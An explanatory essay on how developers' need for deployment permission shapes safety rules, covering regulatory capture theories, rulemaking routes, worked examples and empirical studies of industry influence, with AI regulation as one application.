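# How developers' demand for deployment permission shapes the content of AI safety rules

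## What deployment permission is, and how to tell lenient, rigorous and procedural rules apart

Deployment permission is the legal authority that a developer needs before it may sell, release or operate a product. Governments require it for new medicines, airliners, rockets and many industrial chemicals, but not for most consumer goods. A firm that earns nothing until it gets permission has good reason to want written rules on how to get it, and its engineers usually know the product better than the officials do. Such firms therefore often write the first draft of the rules themselves. People have long disagreed about whether rules written this way protect the public. Critics speak of regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry's interests instead of the public's. This dispute has arisen over drones, commercial space launch and novel therapies. It extended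 to artificial intelligence (AI) in 2026, when the US government began to restrict the release of AI models.

### Default prohibition and default permission

With rare exceptions, a new painkiller is illegal to sell in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The company must first show that the drug is safe and effective for its intended use. This is a default prohibition, under which a product is illegal until a government allows it. A new lipstick is legal to sell unless a government restricts it, which is a default permission. *Is It Really 'FDA Approved'?*, an FDA consumer guide, explains that cosmetics must be safe and properly labelled but, apart from most colour additives, don't need approval. It is up to the government to find a problem with the lipstick and act on it.

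Under a default prohibition in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, "no person may" manufacture a new chemical substance until the maker has given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days' notice and the agency has reviewed the notice and reached a decision.

Under default permission, manufacturers can deploy without a rule, so they see most new rules as a burden. Some firms want rules anyway, for instance to replace differing state laws with a single federal one (pre-emption). Under default prohibition, the lack of a rule is itself an obstacle, because nobody knows what evidence will satisfy the regulator.

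The economist Ariel Stern measured that obstacle for medical devices in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017). Stern found that the first company to bring a new type of device to the FDA spent 34 percent, or 7.2 months, longer in the approval process than the companies that followed. By a rough calculation, such a delay costs upwards of 7 percent of the total expense of bringing a high-risk device to market. Technological novelty explained little of the delay, and published guidelines mattered much more. Approval times for later entrants fell by about 40 percent, or 6.1 months, once the FDA had issued formal guidance on nine kinds of device, according to the Smith School of Business's account of the research, *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*. Stern suggested that firms work with the agency well before they apply, to help it develop its evaluation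 standards.

Stern measured speed, not safety. A firm may reach the market sooner under a demanding test it can read in advance than under a vague one, so its wish for a written rule is weak evidence of how strict a rule it wants. An industry under a default prohibition ultimately needs an enabling rule, a general rule that makes the prohibited activity legal for anyone who meets its conditions, and the argument is over what those conditions should be.

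### How firms come to write the first draft

The most direct route starts with an exemption, which is conditional permission for one applicant to depart from a general rule. The applicant has to make the safety case. According to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) *Petition for Exemption or Rulemaking FAQ*, a company seeking relief from an FAA rule must explain why the exemption would serve the public interest and how it would keep safety at least equal to what the rule provides. If the FAA decides to publish the petition, it typically gives the public 20 days to comment.

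An exemption binds only its holder, but its conditions can later become a general rule. Congress has created a regular process for this in the transport of hazardous materials. Under Title 49 of the U.S. Code, a company can apply for a "special permit" to depart from the regulations, and must supply a safety analysis that justifies the departure. The permit lasts up to two years and can be renewed, usually for up to four years at a time. Once a permit has been in continuous effect for ten years, the Department of Transportation has one year to review whether to add its terms to the general regulations. It must then either start a rulemaking or publish its reasons for not doing so.

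*PHMSA Adopts 96 SPs into the Hazardous Materials Regulations* (EHS Daily Advisor, 2016) reports that the department's Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) adopted 96 special permits into its regulations in a single rule in 2016, on top of 94 since 2008. The earlier 94 had affected 13,947 permit holders. In August 2026 PHMSA converted two more, which let carriers empty certain containers without first unloading them from the truck. The text of that rule, *Hazardous Materials* (2026), lists six commenters, most of them trade associations. Five were in favour. The one objector, a private citizen named William Forbes, warned about the use of such containers to deliver gasoline to customers' vehicles, and PHMSA responded by excluding petroleum distillate fuels from the provision on drums. It also turned down a trade association's request to let more combinations of chemicals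 travel together, but the industry's text remained largely intact. Both permits had been in use for more than 20 years, though, a record that no new technology can have.

Firms also draft rules through committees set up by the government. A US agency may charter a rulemaking committee, drawn largely from industry, to recommend rules before the agency proposes any. The FAA has a standing one, the Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee (ARAC), and sets up others for single subjects such as cybersecurity or air tours. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General Rulemaking Procedures*, when the FAA accepts an ARAC recommendation to change a rule, it ordinarily publishes a proposal to make that change. Recommendations can include the wording of the new rule. In one report to the FAA, ARAC members set out the existing text of each regulation they wanted changed, their reasons and, where appropriate,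 the replacement text. The ARAC (2024) minutes for September list new members by the interest they represent. These interests include commercial drones, air carriers, private aircraft owners and aerospace engineers, and one member represents public citizens and passengers.

Consensus standards are a less visible route to deployment permission. A private standards body, usually with heavy industry membership, agrees on a technical standard, and a regulator may then accept compliance with it as proof that a product meets the law. The drafters' power depends on what the government has already decided. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, would have public authorities set the acceptable failure rate and bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) translate it into engineering requirements. According to the paper, as of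 April 2026 no major jurisdiction had set such a rate for AI, and existing AI standards dealt almost exclusively with process. If the government sets no rate, a standards body has to choose one itself or write a standard without one.

A company or trade association can also skip the regulator and give a legislator a draft statute, known as a model bill. A bill can settle matters that no agency committee controls, including which agency enforces the law and whether the law overrides state law.

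Finally, a firm can publish its internal practice, and a legislature can then copy it. This has happened with safety frameworks, the documents in which developers of the most capable AI models describe how they assess and limit severe risks. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI wrote theirs as company policy. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that by July 2026 the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 were among the laws making such frameworks mandatory. The same paper criticises the companies for setting their danger thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. If a legislature makes the frameworks compulsory without setting such thresholds itself, the law will have the same gap.

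### From draft to federal rule

In the United States, an agency that accepts a committee's recommendation turns it into a proposed rule and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, for anyone to comment on. The law sets no minimum comment period, though a presidential order recommends at least 60 days, according to Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025). If the rule is "significant", the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews the draft, generally within 90 days, with one possible extension of 30. The agency then publishes the final rule, answers the main comments, and sends the rule to Congress before it takes effect. The 2026 hazardous-materials rule took 13 months from proposal to final text and skipped White House review because it did not count as significant. The order of these steps favours whoever drafts early,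 because a committee can work on the text before the public sees it, while an outside critic gets a couple of months to comment on a document whose structure is already in place.

### Lenient, rigorous and procedural rules

A lenient rule lets developers comply without reducing risk much below the level they would have chosen anyway. A rigorous rule sets a safety outcome or test that a product can fail, and keeps failing products off the market. It is often a performance-based standard, which sets the required result and lets the firm choose the method. A procedural rule requires plans, disclosures, records or audits without setting how safe the product must be. The EU AI Act contains many procedural duties. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a developer that must document known bias risks in its training data, but does not have to predict how a bank's use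 of the model would create different risks in Frankfurt and in London.

These labels overlap. "Procedural" describes what a rule contains and "lenient" describes what it achieves, so a paperwork duty may well be lenient in effect, and so may an impressive-looking number. Four questions help to place a rule:

1. Does the rule set an outcome that a product can fail?
2. Who measures it? The FDA, for example, mostly reviews tests that manufacturers have run, but it tests batches of some biological products itself.
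3. Who can refuse permission? In 1960 an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, had that power over the sedative thalidomide, and refused to approve it for want of evidence.
4. What happens if the regulator is late or the firm falls short? When the EPA misses its deadline on a new chemical, it must refund the fee, but it still owes a decision and the maker still has to wait. Other statutes have treated an agency's silence as consent.

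Two invented rules for pavement delivery robots show how to apply the questions. Under the first, nobody may operate a robot until the regulator finds, from tests by a laboratory it chooses, that the robot will seriously injure bystanders less than once per million hours. The second requires every operator to publish a plan for managing the risk of injury, or pay a fine.

| Question | Numerical risk limit | Duty to publish a safety plan |
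|---|---|---|
| An outcome the product can fail? | Yes, one serious injury per million hours | No; a dangerous robot with a published plan complies |
| Who measures? | A laboratory the regulator chooses | Nobody measures injuries; anyone can see whether a plan exists |
| Who can refuse permission? | The regulator | Nobody |
| If the regulator is late? | The robot waits | The regulator has no decision to make |
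| If the firm falls short? | The robot stays off the street | The operator pays a fine and carries on |

By these answers, the limit is rigorous and the plan is procedural, but small changes in drafting can undo that. If injuries occur at random and at a constant rate, a tester needs about three million hours without an injury to be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below one per million hours. A hundred robots working ten hours a day would take more than eight years to reach that total. No firm has such a record before launch, so in practice the laboratory would rely on a simulation, and whoever chooses its assumptions strongly influences the result. If the provision lets the operator choose them and approves any application the regulator has not answered within 60 days, it becomes lenient even though the numerical limit is the same.

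The number may also be too lenient from the start. If trial robots already injure someone only once in five million hours, the limit would allow them to injure people five times as often. Readers can't tell this from the text of the rule unless they know what firms were doing before. The plan has more force if the regulator can reject a poor one, or if the operator commits an offence by departing from it.

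### One law, several types, and change over time

A single statute can contain all three kinds of rule. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the rule for approving new drugs is rigorous, because a drug can fail and the FDA can keep it off the market. The rule for many moderate-risk medical devices is close to lenient. The manufacturer has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, so it need not make the device any safer than that one, although the FDA can add special testing requirements for a given type of device. The rule for advertising a dietary supplement with a claim such as "calcium builds strong bones" is procedural. The company must notify the FDA and print a disclaimer that the agency has not evaluated the claim.

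Rules can also change after they are drafted. The 1938 drug law required companies to send the FDA evidence of safety before marketing a drug, but the application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency intervened, and companies generally did not have to prove that the drug worked. In 1962 Congress began requiring substantial evidence of effectiveness from controlled studies and an affirmative decision by the agency. A later review found that about a third of the drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 were ineffective, according to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*. Chemicals law changed similarly in 2016, when an amendment required an affirmative finding by the EPA before a company could manufacture a new substance (Squire Patton Boggs, 2016).

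Drug laws became stricter largely because of disasters. The 1938 bill had stalled under heavy resistance until an untested medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people, and the 1962 amendments followed the discovery that thalidomide caused severe birth defects. Without such pressure, a notification requirement can go decades without becoming an approval requirement. Makers of infant formula must notify the FDA 90 days before they sell it, and makers of supplements with certain new ingredients must do so 75 days before, but neither needs approval. For formula, Congress also requires specific nutrients, yearly inspections and compulsory recalls. Supplement makers must follow good manufacturing practice and are responsible for the safety of their products, but the FDA does not review most supplements before they go on sale, and many are sold without the agency being notified.

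## What theories of regulation predict when firms need permission

Most theories of regulation start with firms already in business. A developer under a default prohibition usually isn't, which changes the rules these theories predict it will ask for.

### What firms seek from a rule

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which "is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Because governments can coerce people, they can do things that firms can't do for themselves, including pay subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes and enforce fixed prices. A subsidy attracts newcomers who want a share of it, so Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over entry instead. Politicians grant this control because the industry gives them votes and campaign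 resources in return, while each voter loses too little to bother finding out. Stigler pointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and had not let in any new trunk carriers since its creation in 1938.

Stigler's statistical evidence was uneven. Truck weight limits in the early 1930s fitted the theory quite well. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many trucks, and where railway hauls were long, so trucks threatened the railways less. Limits were also higher where roads were better. Stigler also expected larger and more urban occupations to win licensing laws earlier. But across 11 occupations, more than half of the estimated effects were not statistically significant, and he conceded that the results were "not robust".

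The theory implies that rules will contain conditions that established firms can meet more easily than newcomers. When a product can't yet be sold without a waiver, the established firms are the few that hold one. A general rule permitting sales would let in their competitors, so they have reason to want it modelled on what they already do. Some may prefer to keep their waivers and have no general rule.

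Stigler accepted that his theory would be wrong if a group with more to gain and lower costs of political action lost to a group with less to gain and higher costs. In safety regulation, that would mean a well-organised industry losing to scattered bystanders. But he also treated burdensome rules as exceptions that the theory could explain, so a single defeat for industry would be weak evidence against it. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Sam Peltzman, an economist who extended the theory, is less absolute and accepts that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still favour large firms, because they can bear costs such as those of FDA drug trials far more easily than small firms can.

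A firm can profit from a costly rule if the rule costs its competitors more. Steven Salop and David Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, modelled a dominant firm surrounded by small competitors. When a mandatory product standard raises the small firms' costs, they produce less and the market price goes up. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost. It doesn't have to drive anyone out of business, or sell at a loss in the meantime as it would in a price war. If the dominant firm keeps its output constant, the rise in price is

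ΔMC ÷ (1 + ε ÷ ((1 − σ) × εₛ))

Here ΔMC is the increase in the small firms' marginal cost, σ is the dominant firm's market share, and ε and εₛ measure how strongly demand and the small firms' supply respond to price. Suppose the dominant firm has 60 percent of the market, ε is 0.5 and εₛ is 1. A standard that adds 9 dollars to the small firms' cost per unit then raises the price by 4 dollars. The dominant firm profits as long as compliance costs it less than 4 dollars per unit, whether or not the standard improves safety.

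This theory predicts who will bear the cost of a rule but gives little indication of how strict the rule will be. A rigorous rule would often put smaller rivals at a disadvantage, since testing is expensive. The theory would be weakened if dominant firms regularly backed rules that spared their smaller rivals, or that raised their own costs per unit more than those of their rivals.

The economist Bruce Yandle arrived at a similar idea while reviewing regulations for the US government in the 1970s. Industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules, and some feared that the government's economists would get rid of the rules. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this using the example of laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support such laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because they sell illegal liquor while the bars are shut. Regulators go along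 because simple, uniform rules are easy to enforce and leave fewer chances to make a mistake.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle added that the bootleggers care mostly about the details. They would support a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays but not a ban on drinking it. Established firms likewise favour standards that prescribe a technology they already use and set stricter limits for new plants than for old ones. They are unlikely to support performance-based standards, because these let a competitor win with a cheaper method. Yandle's best example is a 1977 US clean-air law that required expensive scrubbers on every new coal-fired power station, including those that burned clean coal. Most environmental groups and the producers of dirty coal welcomed it.

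Under a default prohibition, a developer is more like the bar owner than the bootlegger, because it wants to be allowed to sell. The bootleggers are the firms that profit while the developer is kept out of the market. Yandle mentions drug companies with approved products, which benefit when consumer groups urge the FDA to be cautious about new ones. Once a developer has its own permission, it may well come to favor restrictions on others.

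It would count against Yandle's theory if established firms campaigned for a performance-based standard that any method could meet, or if a rule lasted that only one of the two groups had supported. In *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), another economist applied the theory to a long career in government and found the pattern to be universal. That universality may be a weakness in the theory, since almost any rule has both a moral argument and a beneficiary.

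### Why a rule that suits industry may not be capture

Stigler recommended that researchers infer a regulation's purpose from who gained by it. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, blame this method for many unproven claims of capture. They quote the economist Roger Noll, who pointed out that every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners is virtually certain to succeed.

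One of Carpenter and Moss's examples is a US limit on cotton dust in workplaces. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes to the limit once they complied with it, and presumed that the firms had come to value it as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, public support or the difficulty of passing any law in Washington could explain the rule's survival just as well. They also discount a letter of 1892, in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president that the new Interstate Commerce Commission could be made "of great use to the railroads". Scholars have repeatedly quoted the letter as proof of capture, but it records only what Olney expected to happen.

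Carpenter's *Protection without Capture* (2004) shows mathematically that a regulator with no favourites can produce the pattern that looks like capture. The agency in its model reviews new drugs and guards its reputation for protecting the public. It can't easily take back an approval, so it keeps collecting evidence until the benefit of approving outweighs both the likely damage to its reputation and the value of learning more. It decides sooner on products from firms it knows well, even if their safety record is worse than average. It also decides sooner on the first treatments for a disease, because patients press hardest for those, and well-funded companies tend to be first. A later drug waits longer even if it is better. A delay that a large company can absorb may also cripple a start-up. Large firms' success under a rule is therefore poor evidence of capture, because it is equally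 consistent with honest caution.

Carpenter and Moss argue that to prove regulatory capture, a researcher must first state what the public interest requires, in a form that others could refute. The researcher must then show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests, and that the industry deliberately caused an appreciable part of that shift. They admit that this standard may miss real cases. They find the evidence of deliberate industry action inconclusive even for the Civil Aeronautics Board, which they consider the closest to a proven case in the United States.

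When firms petition for a rule and sit on the committee that drafts it, their actions and many of their aims are on record. It is harder to say what a rule serving only the public would have contained. Almost any enabling rule moves policy towards what the industry wants, because the product was illegal before, but the public may want the product too.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, a rule still does more good than no regulation would, though less than it could. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government scrapped the rule or replaced it entirely. Repealing an enabling rule brings back the prohibition, so it would not achieve the deregulation that Stigler's followers have tended to recommend as the cure for capture. The more relevant danger for new technologies is what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture,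 in which firms make a rule weaker than the public interest requires.

### What the regulator is willing to sign

An agency like the one in Carpenter's model will want evidence about the harms the public would blame it for. Its caution can also benefit business. In *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, Carpenter, Justin Grimmer and Eric Lomazoff (2009) study a regulator that can require a firm to run experiments and can veto its product. The firm knows more about the product's quality than the regulator does, but neither is certain of it. The firm can run up to two experiments before it applies for approval, and the regulator sets a higher standard than the firm would.

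Suppose a firm's existing knowledge of its product is equivalent to ten earlier tests, and the regulator requires an expected success rate of at least 41 percent. A better product passed four of the ten tests, so it starts at 40 percent, and one successful trial raises it to 5 out of 11, or 45 percent. A worse product passed three, so it starts at 30 percent and needs two successful trials to reach 5 out of 12, or just under 42 percent. The regulator can't see the earlier tests, so it has to judge by the trials and the firm's decision to apply. If the regulator couldn't block sales, the firm could sell at once and would have little reason to pay for trials.

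As a result, buyers know more about the products on sale. In the model, they buy more and switch more readily to better products, even if approval does little to improve average safety. An industry with nervous customers could therefore gain from a regulator that actually rejects products. This prediction would be wrong in practice if buyers treated approved products the same as those sold under a waiver. The model also assumes unbiased experiments and leaves out some of the costs of approval. If a firm can slant the tests, as it could by choosing the assumptions in a simulation, buyers learn much less from approval.

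A regulator's power to refuse permission also gives firms a stronger motive to comply than fines do. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that drug companies obey the rules because they can't enter the market otherwise, whereas large technology firms often treat fines as a routine expense. But a regulator needs to know what to test for. Carpenter and Carson Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI*, doubt that a simple version of drug approval would suit the most capable AI models, partly because the product is hard to define and the possible harms are deeply uncertain.

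A regulator may choose a procedural rule without any pressure from industry. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer point out that a rule can prescribe the technology a firm uses, the result it achieves or the planning it does beforehand. Prescribing a technology works if firms are alike and their methods are stable, and prescribing a result works if the regulator can measure it at reasonable cost. Where firms differ and the harm is hard to measure, the best remaining option may be to make each firm study its own hazards and write a plan for controlling them, which Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation.

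These rules vary in how much they demand. Since the 1990s, American meat and poultry plants have had to identify where food could become contaminated, set limits for each point and monitor them. The plants don't need approval for their plans, but government inspectors can check the records, take samples and find a plan inadequate. A Massachusetts law required factories that used large quantities of toxic chemicals to write a plan for using less, but they did not have to follow the plan, and the public could not read it.

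Coglianese and Lazer assume a government that is trying to do what is best for society, and ask which kind of rule would work. If real regulators behave that way, procedural rules should appear where harm is hard to measure, and rules that require results should replace them as measurement improves. A procedural rule would count against this explanation if the harm were easy to measure, or if the rule stayed procedural long after good measurements existed. In such cases the rule may simply be lenient. Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms probably won't carry out costly plans unless the regulator can force them to.

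The regulator's ignorance also supports a less charitable explanation. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who know little about AI turn for advice to dominant technology companies, which have strong incentives to promote rules they are best placed to satisfy. Both explanations predict procedural rules for a new technology, so a better way to distinguish them is to look at what happens to the rules once the regulator knows more.

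### What a firm would choose

An invented example shows how the need for permission and the regulator's attitude interact. A firm looks ahead 60 months. It would earn $10 million a month from legal sales, but earns only $1 million a month while operating under a waiver. A procedural rule would cost the firm $5 million to comply with, but the regulator is reluctant to sign it and would take 30 months to do so. A rigorous rule would cost $40 million, but the regulator would sign it after 12 months.

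| Situation | Earned under waiver ($m) | Earned from legal sales ($m) | Cost of the rule ($m) | Net ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural rule after 30 months | 30 | 300 | 5 | 325 |
| Rigorous rule after 12 months | 12 | 480 | 40 | 452 |
| Procedural rule after 12 months | 12 | 480 | 5 | 487 |
| Waiver for all 60 months | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Sales already legal, no rule | 0 | 600 | 0 | 600 |

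The firm prefers either rule to staying on its waiver, and prefers the rigorous rule to the procedural one by 127 million dollars. The rigorous rule costs it 35 million more, but each month of delay costs it 9 million, so it does better with the rigorous rule if that rule arrives at least four months sooner. If the regulator would sign the procedural rule after 12 months too, the firm nets 487 million with that rule and has no reason to ask for the rigorous one. If its sales are already legal, it nets 600 million with no rule and opposes both.

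In practice the firm has to guess what the regulator will do. Suppose it asks for the procedural rule and gets it at month 12 if the regulator agrees early, or at month 30 if the regulator holds out. On average, the firm does better asking for this rule than for the rigorous one only if the chance of early agreement is above 78 percent. It therefore does better to ask for the rigorous rule even if it sees only a one-in-four chance that the regulator will hold out.

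This suggests the hypothesis that the need for permission makes firms want a rule, and the regulator's willingness to refuse determines what the rule requires. The history of particular industries can test this. The hypothesis would be wrong if firms regularly pressed for rigorous terms from regulators that would have accepted less, or if regulators with a record of refusing weak proposals still ended up with lenient rules. To avoid circular reasoning, a researcher has to judge willingness to refuse from evidence other than the final rule, such as rejected applications or drafts that the agency sent back. A firm may also be able to bypass the regulator by persuading the legislature to set a deadline or write the rule itself, in which case the legislature's willingness to refuse matters more.

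The example leaves out accidents. Suppose one serious accident at any company would stop the whole industry's sales for a year and cost this firm 120 million dollars. Even if a regulator would approve anything after 12 months, the firm would still choose the rigorous rule if that rule cut the chance of such an accident by more than 29 percentage points. If the shutdown lasted three years, a cut of 10 points would be enough. Because an accident at any company would stop everyone's sales, a careful firm has the most to gain from a rule that binds its careless competitors. Liability also favors rigor, since a firm that expects to pay damages has its own reason to prevent harm, although Coglianese and Lazer note that liability alone is sometimes too weak.

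The example also has only one firm. A competitor with a tenth of the sales would face the same compliance costs, because a test costs the same whoever pays for it. It would net 28 million dollars with the procedural rule after 30 months but only 9.2 million with the rigorous rule after 12, so it would ask the same regulator for the opposite rule. The larger firm can present its preference as concern for safety, and if the rigorous rule drives the competitor out, the larger firm gains again in the way Salop and Scheffman describe. But small firms have some political weight. Stigler found that when the US government handed out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent. If small firms have similar weight on a rulemaking committee, its draft may be more procedural than the industry leader would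 have chosen.

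## What statistical studies show about industry influence on rules

Most statistical research on industry influence compares successive versions of a US federal rule. Researchers record what firms and other groups asked for, then check whether the next version moved toward those requests. Business generally gets more of what it asks for than other groups do, and its advantage in access is greatest before the public sees a draft. It is much harder to tell from this research whether the final rules protect people less well.

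### Comments on published proposals

In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined over 30 rules and almost 1,700 public comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters influenced the final rules and other commenters did not. Business influence also grew as businesses made up a larger share of the commenters. Businesses wrote over 57 percent of the comments, and public-interest groups wrote 6 percent. These were obscure rules, averaging about 42 comments each, so the result may not hold for a rule that attracts wide attention.

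Susan Yackee's related study of 40 rules and 1,444 comments supports that caution. Coders read each comment alongside the draft and final rules and recorded whether the rule moved towards more or less regulation and whether the agency adopted the commenter's main requests. *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (2006) found that interest groups had less influence when Congress was paying attention to a rule, but that the president's attention made no such difference.

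More recent work finds a similar pattern in financial regulation. *Comments That Count* (2026) used a large language model to help analyse letters to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about how companies are governed. Listed companies mostly argued for positions that favoured their managers, and the companies that wrote often had weaker governance. The SEC was more likely to cite their letters in its final rules and to make material changes they wanted.

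When an agency changes a rule as a business requested, that does not prove that pressure caused the change. Businesses often send technical data, and agency staff may accept a comment because it is correct. Susan Yackee's review of the field, *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States* (2018), notes that officials pay more attention to technical arguments than to moral or personal ones. It also cites research that found few major changes at the comment stage. One of Yackee's studies, of 36 transport rules, found that business influenced some rules but did not dominate. Comments from state and local officials may have helped prevent business from dominating by giving the agencies another source of information.

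### Ninety rules on toxic air pollution

*Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) followed 90 EPA rules from the agency's first contacts with outsiders to the revisions it made after publication. Each rule set emission limits for a different industry, such as boat manufacturing or coke ovens. Law students counted the contacts in the EPA's files and classified each significant change to a proposal as weakening or strengthening the rule.

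| Average per rule | Industry | Public-interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts before the proposal | 84 | 0.7 |
| Formal comments on the proposal | 35 | 2.4 |
| Share of rules on which the group commented | 100% | 48% |

Industry also had 86 written exchanges per rule with the EPA in response to formal requests for information. State regulators, some of whom already controlled the same pollutants, had nine contacts per rule. The EPA took nearly four years on average to write a proposal and about 18 months to turn it into a final rule. Nearly all of the agency's outside contact during the longest stage of the process was therefore with industry.

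Commenters raised an average of 22 significant issues per rule, and the EPA made an average of 13 changes in response. About 83 percent of the changes weakened the rule, usually by removing a requirement. Much of this imbalance reflects who commented. The EPA rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one. These figures imply roughly 16 requests to weaken each rule and six to strengthen it. If the EPA had accepted both kinds of request at the same rate, nearly three-quarters of its changes would still have weakened the rules.

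Even the difference in acceptance rates may have an innocent explanation. Deleting a requirement from a rule after the comment period is legally safer for an agency than adding something new, because opponents can complain in court that they had no chance to respond to the addition.

The study has other weaknesses. The coders often disagreed, and on the least reliable measure their agreement score was only 0.36, where 1 would be perfect. The EPA's summaries rarely named the commenters, so Wagner and colleagues assumed that requests to weaken a rule came from industry. They also could not measure how big each change was. An exemption for major polluters and a more flexible way to meet the same limit would each count as one weakening, although the flexibility might not harm the public.

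Court rulings provide better evidence that some of the rules were too weak. For most industries, Congress had told the EPA to set limits at least as strict as the average achieved by the cleanest 12 percent of existing plants, which gave judges a standard to apply. Environmental groups won five of the six challenges that reached judgment. That is a small sample, and the groups presumably chose the rules they thought most vulnerable. Still, Carpenter and Moss require proof of capture to include a testable statement of what the public interest demands, and a legal minimum comes much closer to that than a count of changes does.

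### Influence before any text exists

Comparing a proposed rule with the final rule does not show who shaped the proposal. Wagner and colleagues quote a company official whose team spent about nine months writing a regulation and its supporting explanation. The team gave the EPA the 300-page document well before the agency began its own work, and the official said it had "a tremendous impact". If the EPA had proposed and adopted such a draft unchanged, a study of comments would have found no industry influence.

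In *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* (2011), Susan Yackee used a telephone survey to study this early stage for 19 transport rules. Each began with an advance notice, in which an agency asks for views before it writes a proposal. Of the 126 respondents who answered the question, 49 had also spoken or written to officials privately about the rule, and about half of those thought this had a moderate or large effect. Private lobbying was still associated with success after Yackee controlled for more formal participation. A rule moved in the direction the respondent wanted in 91 of 133 cases, and in 68 of these the respondent wanted less regulation.

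However, lobbyists may overstate their own importance, and most rules don't begin with an advance notice. The survey also covered only people who had sent a written comment, so it missed anyone who lobbied only in private.

Agencies withdrew seven of the 19 rules, six of them without publishing a proposal. Yackee found suggestive evidence that private lobbying contributed to such withdrawals. Even this sample contains only ideas that agencies had announced in an official notice. Researchers have no list of the rules that officials dropped before any notice, or never considered because they expected opposition.

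The imbalance at this stage also appears in financial regulation. Kimberly Krawiec, a law professor, studied the making of the Volcker Rule, which restricts banks' trading on their own account. Financial institutions or their representatives accounted for 93.1 percent of the meetings on the rule, according to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship.

Agencies can resist pressure from interest groups. The Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* reports Rachel Augustine Potter's finding that agencies under such pressure propose complicated rules and allow less time for rulemaking. This may also shut out the public, while a firm that helped draft the rule has less need of a long comment period. The same article reports Maraam Dwidar's finding that agencies respond more to coalitions of varied organisations, which gives firms a reason to recruit allies outside their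 industry.

### Lobbying at White House review

Outside groups get another chance to influence a significant rule when the White House reviews it just before publication. In *Influence and the Administrative Process*, Haeder and Yackee (2015) used software to compare the text agencies submitted for this review with the text they later published, for 1,526 final rules reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011. Groups had lobbied the White House on only 126 of them. The text of those 126 rules changed by an average of 18 percent, and the median change was 11 percent.

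Each additional meeting attended only by industry was associated with a further 2.3 percentage points of change. Haeder and Yackee found no statistically significant effect for meetings attended only by public-interest groups, and concluded that these groups did not appear to have the same influence. Their numbers support that contrast only weakly, because the estimate for public-interest groups was larger, at about 5 points per meeting, but too imprecise to rule out zero.

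The software measured how much a rule changed but not whether it became stricter. Two cases show how the changes varied. After drug companies lobbied on a rule about ozone-depleting substances, the final version gave one asthma drug another year before the rule took effect. After a union of administrative law judges lobbied on a different rule, a compulsory programme that would have taken scheduling away from the judges became a three-year pilot.

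Groups may also lobby hardest on rules that were going to change anyway. Haeder and Yackee used a statistical model to correct for differences between rules that attract lobbying and rules that don't, but they describe their result as an association that may not be causal.

### Drug user fees and review deadlines

Since 1992, drug companies have paid for much of the FDA's review of new medicines. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, a company pays a fee when it applies for approval. In fiscal year 2025, the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.3 million. The FDA uses the money partly to hire reviewers, and in return it commits to deadlines.

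The FDA negotiates these commitments with the industry every five years. It also consults patient and consumer groups, then sends the package to Congress, which has to renew the law. The central commitment is to act on 90 percent of standard applications within ten months and 90 percent of priority applications within six. For most new drugs, these periods start after a 60-day initial check. The FDA can meet a deadline by declining to approve a drug, and missing a deadline doesn't make the drug legal. The industry thus bargains over speed and resources, while Congress sets the test of safety and effectiveness.

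*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, examined the effect of the FDA's review deadlines. After the law setting the deadlines took effect, approvals bunched in the weeks just before a deadline. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before their deadlines had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of a new black-box warning, the FDA's most prominent safety warning. Withdrawals are rare, so the withdrawal estimate was very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.3 to 27.8.

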